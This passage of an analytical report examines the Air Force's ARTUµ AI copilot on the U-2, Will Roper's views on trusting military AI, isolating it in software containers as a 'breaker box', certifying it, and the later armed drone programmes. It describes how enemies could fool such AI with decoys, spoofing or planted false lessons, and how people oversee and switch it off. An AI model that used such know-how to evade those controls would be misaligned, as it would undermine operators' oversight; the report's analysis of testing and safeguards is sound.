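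Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute told Breaking Defense that the flight was "a real step forward" but said the announcement left the limits on the AI unclear. He suspected that the opposing program was a proven algorithm searching for the same targets as a baseline for ARTUµ's performance. Roper described it as trying to thwart ARTUµ, which suggests an opponent instead. Either way, it was not ARTUµ's equal. Roper wrote that the laboratory had no "enemy Artuµ" to train against before the first flight and was now building one. Aviation Week noted that the test also lacked an adversary using countermeasures designed to fool the AI. That is a serious gap because Roper expected enemies to try such countermeasures.

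Hawk Carlisle, a retired general who had run Air Combat Command, thought the flight was "fantastic" but saw "a lot of work still to do", above all in understanding where a person needs to be in the decision process. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, doubted that the technology mattered much for the wars the United States usually fights. He said AI could improve targeting in a full-scale war but was of "very limited utility" in counterinsurgency, maritime patrol and the enforcement of no-fly zones. Roper was preparing for a war with China, so Aboulafia's objection is mainly about how likely such a war is. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine fourteen months later made it harder to plan on large wars being rare.

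The Air Force's claim to a first also needs qualifying. Oriana Pawlyk, in *Air Force U-2 Surveillance Plane Flies First Mission with AI Copilot* (2020), noted that F-16s had carried an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions for six years. If the pilot loses consciousness, the system takes over the controls, flies the plane to a safe altitude and returns control. It had more command of an aircraft than ARTUµ did, although, unlike ARTUµ, it was not trained by playing games. In September 2023, machine-learning software flew an experimental F-16, the X-62A VISTA, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024, after about two dozen such flights, some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

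### Logging the AI as a pilot

The flight manifest for 15 December listed two pilots, Vudu and ARTUµ. Roper said the 9th Reconnaissance Wing at Beale made this decision locally, because it had to list the AI somehow and was unsure whether to call it a system or a pilot. He thought the choice was correct and would have far-reaching consequences for the Air Force.

His reason was that people know a pilot has good and bad days, whereas they may expect equipment to work as its physics dictates. He argued that a neural network's decisions are more like a person's than like the workings of a machine "built on fundamental physics". If the Air Force thought of ARTUµ as a pilot, it would trust the AI only under conditions and risks that the service understood.

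The comparison is useful as a warning against overconfidence, but Roper pushed it too far. He said the Air Force should expect AI to have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, which the service already knows how to manage. But earlier in the same conversation he had said that the weaknesses of algorithms would be "very different than our humans". The earlier remark fits ARTUµ better. No human pilot would have needed to learn that enemy air defenses do not shoot down enemy planes, so an instructor used to human mistakes might never think to check for an error like this.

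## Trust, testing and handing over tasks step by step

If an instructor cannot guess how a program will fail, the Air Force needs another basis for relying on it. In December 2020, Roper told the Defense Writers Group that trusting AI means trusting it "under conditions and risks that are understood", not thinking it infallible. He added that the military had not yet built up any of that understanding.

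By this definition, a pilot trusts a program with a particular task in particular conditions. The same pilot might rely on ARTUµ to search for missile launchers in open desert but not in a city full of trucks.

Roper compared trust in AI to pilots' trust in stealth. Pilots fly stealth aircraft into radar coverage that would be deadly for other planes, knowing that poor maintenance would make them "a sitting duck". They do so because they know what stealth can do and because ground crews look after it. That attitude is sensible, but stealth is much easier to check than a neural network. Engineers can measure how strongly an aircraft reflects radar from each angle, and inspectors can find a damaged coating. A neural network may recognize one launcher and miss another that a person would find almost identical, and no inspection before takeoff would reveal the fault.

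Roper thought AI was, for now, "too fragile" to take over completely when an enemy might be interfering with it, but "too powerful" to leave behind when it worked well. In *Skyborg*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, Davis quotes his prediction that the next generation of pilots would not be ready to hand over control to AI but would not want to go into combat without it.

### Why an enemy could fool it

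Roper explained the fragility by comparing war with games. A program that plays chess or Go against itself soon works out the rules. He thought the same was true of the simulator in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI fight a human F-16 pilot in August 2020. A war with China would have no such rules, so the program would have to extrapolate from the situations it had practiced, and the enemy could look for situations where this fails.

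Suppose the launchers in every training mission stood near roads, because the designers assumed that trucks would deliver them. The program would learn to search along roads first. An enemy who discovered or guessed this could put six plywood launchers beside a road and hide the real ones in a quarry. The AI would then find the decoys faster than a person could. The decoys might fool a human analyst too, but an analyst could wonder why they had been left in the open.

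Such tricks are forms of counter-AI, techniques an enemy uses to deceive or disrupt an AI system. In his 2024 interview at CSIS, Roper listed jamming AI, spoofing it and "algorithmic camouflage". In 2020 he saw two possible outcomes. AI might prove so easy to break that counter-AI would cancel out its value for both sides, or measures and countermeasures might stay roughly balanced, as they have with radar and stealth, and the better-prepared side would gain an edge. His case for buying AI quickly is much stronger under the second outcome.

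### The breaker box

Roper's main technical answer was containerization, packaging software so that each part runs in isolation and can be switched on or off without affecting the rest. He compared it to a breaker box for code. ARTUµ had access to the U-2's radar and navigation but not to its flight controls, so a mistake by the AI could not move those controls.

The U-2 Federal Laboratory managed its software containers with Kubernetes, a tool that Google created. According to Defense News (2021), some of the laboratory's five members thought Kubernetes would be useless on an aircraft with a single processing board, but a demonstration in September 2020 showed that it worked. The laboratory also built an open software architecture for the plane and could then add machine-learning algorithms from Sandia National Laboratories in less than 30 minutes.

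Roper said that without containers, certifying the AI's safety would have been "a nightmare". He also said they save "all the regression testing", which overstates their benefit. Isolation can help show that a new version of the AI has not disturbed the flight controls, but not that it still recognizes launchers as well as the old one did. Directive 3000.09 also requires regression tests whenever developers change a weapon's software. Containers on one computer usually share its processor and operating system, so a certifier has to check that a runaway program in one cannot slow down the others.

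Roper wanted the pilot to have a knob for the AI's role, and several on-off breakers could serve as one. Separate breakers for the radar, navigation and flight controls would give eight settings, from the AI doing nothing to the AI flying the plane. The pilot still could not adjust how the AI used the radar once it had control of it, as on the December flight.

### Threading the radar maze

Roper's example of turning the AI up was a U-2 that has to fly through a dense maze of enemy radars. The pilot might hand over the stick and rudder so that the AI could "thread the needle". In more detail, the handover might go like this:

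1. The AI runs the radar and works out a course while the pilot flies.
2. The gaps in the enemy's coverage become too narrow for the pilot to steer through reliably.
3. The pilot gives the AI access to the flight controls.
4. Once the plane is through, the pilot takes them back.

Roper claimed that if designers give the pilot this choice, the risk changes from a safety risk to a mission risk, which "warfighters are trained to evaluate". This affects who decides, because a certifier must be satisfied that an aircraft is safe before it flies, while commanders and pilots can accept a mission risk if the mission is worth it.

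Roper is mostly right about the first step. If the AI points the radar at the wrong valley, the plane still flies normally. A fighter the radar missed could kill the pilot, but crews already accept that kind of danger in combat.

The claim fails at the third step because an AI with the flight controls can stall or overstress the aircraft, and the U-2 has only a narrow range of safe speeds at its usual altitude. The breaker removes this danger only while it is off. A certifier would still need to know how well the AI flies and whether the pilot could recover the plane after taking over halfway through a turn. Giving the AI the controls is still a safety risk, even if the pilot may be right to accept it to avoid a missile.

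The dogfights with the X-62A, an experimental F-16, show one way to give an AI the flight controls under human supervision. A safety pilot sat on board, ready to switch the AI off. According to Edwards Air Force Base, no safety pilot had to do so during the dogfights. But a safety pilot's main job is to watch the AI, while a U-2 pilot facing missiles would have to worry about those too.

### Certifying an AI like a pilot

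The Air Force has a process for deciding when a person is ready for operations, and Roper wanted an equivalent for AI operators. The plan for ARTUµ involved potentially millions of virtual missions, including some against itself.

A program can take far more tests than any human pilot could. If it completed a million independent simulated missions without failing, the Air Force could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about three in a million. But that figure applies only to missions like the simulated ones, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Real flights can also differ from simulations without an enemy. DARPA (2023) reported that the first AI flights on the X-62A had no major issues but did not entirely match the simulations. An examiner tests a human pilot in far fewer situations, but can assume that a pilot who handles those well will handle many others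 sensibly.

Certification is harder still if the AI keeps learning. Roper hoped that when one aircraft discovered something, the AI on every other aircraft would learn it too, as he said Tesla cars do when one hits a pothole. This would spread corrections quickly but could also spread a false lesson planted by the enemy. Retraining can make a neural network worse at tasks it used to do well, so each update would need fresh tests. At CSIS, Roper said the two sides might one day have to retrain their AI minute by minute, though he would have been glad to see the Pentagon produce new software in a day.

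Roper also wanted hackers to attack ARTUµ. He was discussing with the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, how to do this at DEF CON 29, a hacker conference planned for August 2021. The Air Force would fix any weaknesses the hackers found and then try to break the fixes. This part of his method is best suited to finding deceptions that the designers had not imagined, but a public contest could also show foreign militaries where the program is weak.

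Finally, pilots would learn the AI's habits in exercises. In an interview with the journalist Harry Lye, apparently from 2019, Roper said the Air Force wanted to "earn our way" to the ethical problems of autonomous drones. Skyborg's performance would help the Pentagon decide how much autonomy to allow and what restrictions to impose. By December 2020 he sounded less patient. He said it made no sense to study anything in the era of AI and it was better to let the AI start "doing and learning". This is hard to reconcile with his definition of trust, since somebody has to study the risks before anyone can understand them. It makes more sense as advice about exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

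Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School now help design and test AI agents in a project called Have Remy, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). Pilots who help build an agent are likely to know more about its failings than pilots who receive a finished one.

### Cheap drones and crewed fighters

Roper would give AI more independence when the Air Force had less to lose. He thought AI could already fly Skyborg's attritable aircraft alone, because they were meant to take risks and "AI has no fear". He was also confident that the crewed fighter in the Next Generation Air Dominance program would carry an AI co-pilot. The harder question, according to Breaking Defense's *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, was which tasks the pilot should hand over and when. Because the fighter was valuable and its missions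 might be more critical, Roper wanted AI to support the pilot, who would step in when an enemy interfered with the AI.

This scale measures only the Air Force's potential losses, not the harm a deceived drone could do with a missile. An armed drone therefore needs separate limits for flying and for using its weapon.

The breaker box could provide them, although Roper did not explain how. The AI could fully control the flying but have no access to the weapon until a person chose a target. This would fit Davis's description of Skyborg drones firing at targets that their human wingmen had designated. However, a drone that lost its link could not attack a new target, which would make it less useful against an enemy who jams communications. A pilot relying on the AI's report might also designate a bus that the AI had mistaken for a launcher.

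The drones also became more expensive. An early Air Force program for low-cost aircraft aimed for $3 million each. By 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall expected their successors to cost about a third as much as an F-35, or $25 million to $30 million each by the estimate of Roper's interviewer at CSIS. In that interview, Roper warned against aircraft that are too costly to lose but not good enough to be decisive. By his own standard, a drone that costs eight to ten times the original target would need closer human supervision.

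### Comparison with the AI ethics principles

Roper's method fits the Pentagon's AI ethics principles of "governable" and "reliable" better than "traceable". This comparison is the report's own analysis, since Roper did not present his method as a way to comply with those principles.

Running the AI in a container with access only to the radar and navigation helps define its use, and virtual missions, hackers and exercises would supply many of the tests that the **reliable** principle requires. Continuous learning is a problem because, if the AI changes overnight, the previous day's test results are for a version no longer in use.

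The principle that military AI should be traceable depends on people being able to understand and audit it, but Roper relied heavily on pilots' instinct, which leaves no record to audit. He could answer that pilots need not understand the AI as long as engineers do, just as a stealth pilot need not understand radar physics, but engineers understand radar reflection far better than they understand a neural network's individual decisions. Logs of each container's inputs and outputs would help investigators establish what the AI did, though not necessarily why.

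The breaker box comes close to putting the "governable" principle into practice, which requires a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves. But a breaker helps only if someone can reach it in time. The U-2's pilot had no override for the radar, and if the pilot could not cut ARTUµ off from it either, the test lacked the safeguard that Roper's own design could have provided. The principle also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences, and in a cockpit Roper left much of that to the pilot.

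A pilot who decides how much work to give the AI also fits the "responsible" principle fairly well. Roper's account of trust does not address "equitable", the principle about unintended bias. This omission matters little for a radar search but could matter a lot for software that identifies people.

### Will pilots know when to trust it?

Roper predicted that pilots would gain an instinct for when their AI was performing well. To test this, researchers could count how often pilots leave a failing AI in control and how often they take over from an AI that would have done better than they did. If he is right, both errors should become rarer with experience, including when somebody is trying to deceive the AI.

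The aims of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) included measuring, calibrating and predicting human trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE*. One contractor, SoarTech, modeled pilots' trust from physiological data and their interactions with the system, as Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including the dogfights.

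The published results provide little evidence about instinct. Officials withheld the AI's win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Defense One (2024) quotes the program manager, Ryan Hefron, telling reporters that the purpose was to show that such AI could be tested safely. No safety pilot had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, which is encouraging but also means they offered no example of a pilot rescuing the plane from a failing AI. The sample was also small. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights and no pilot had needed to switch the AI off, that would be consistent with pilots needing to do so on as many as 13 percent of flights over the long run.

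Annett and Giordano (2026) give reasons to expect the opposite of Roper's prediction. In *Losing the Loop*, they argue that people think less deeply about a system's actions as it becomes more autonomous, and defer to it when it seems reliable. Their essay includes no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the worry. If an AI fails on one mission in 100, a pilot who has flown 50 missions with it has about a 60 percent chance of never having seen it fail. Routine flying would teach that pilot very little about when to take over.

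Exercises could help if instructors deliberately made the AI fail. Annett and Giordano also propose auditable decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates. The checkpoints have the advantage of not depending on the pilot to notice that something is wrong. Like Roper, Annett and Giordano would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission.

At CSIS, the interviewer said he had heard that pilots love working with drone wingmen in simulators. But pilots who enjoy working with a drone can still trust it at the wrong moments.

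### What became of ARTUµ and Skyborg

Before he left office in January 2021, Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had "a really good chance" of entering operations by that summer. There seems to be no public record that it flew a real mission or that hackers attacked it at DEF CON. The laboratory had moved on to another project it would not discuss, so later work may have stayed secret.

Skyborg had a clearer legacy. Roper said at CSIS that its main achievement was completing the shared autonomy software, along with work on how to network the aircraft. Skyborg helped lead to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is producing armed drones to fly with crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for the first two types, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury.

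The Air Force still buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft, as Roper wanted. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reports that the Air Force selected six companies to supply the software, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three firms besides the two manufacturers. It is unclear how the two counts relate.

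Both drones have now fired a missile. The Vengeance fired at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in November 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The Air Force had first flown it with inert weapons to check its handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it carried out operator commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). This gradual approach resembles Roper's, but checking that a drone obeys commands does not show whether it can resist an enemy's attempts to deceive it.

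Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reports that in September 2026 the drones were flying alongside crewed fighters, but trials of teamwork had not yet begun. The Air Force, which wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032, had therefore ordered production before those trials could show how well pilots judge when to rely on them.
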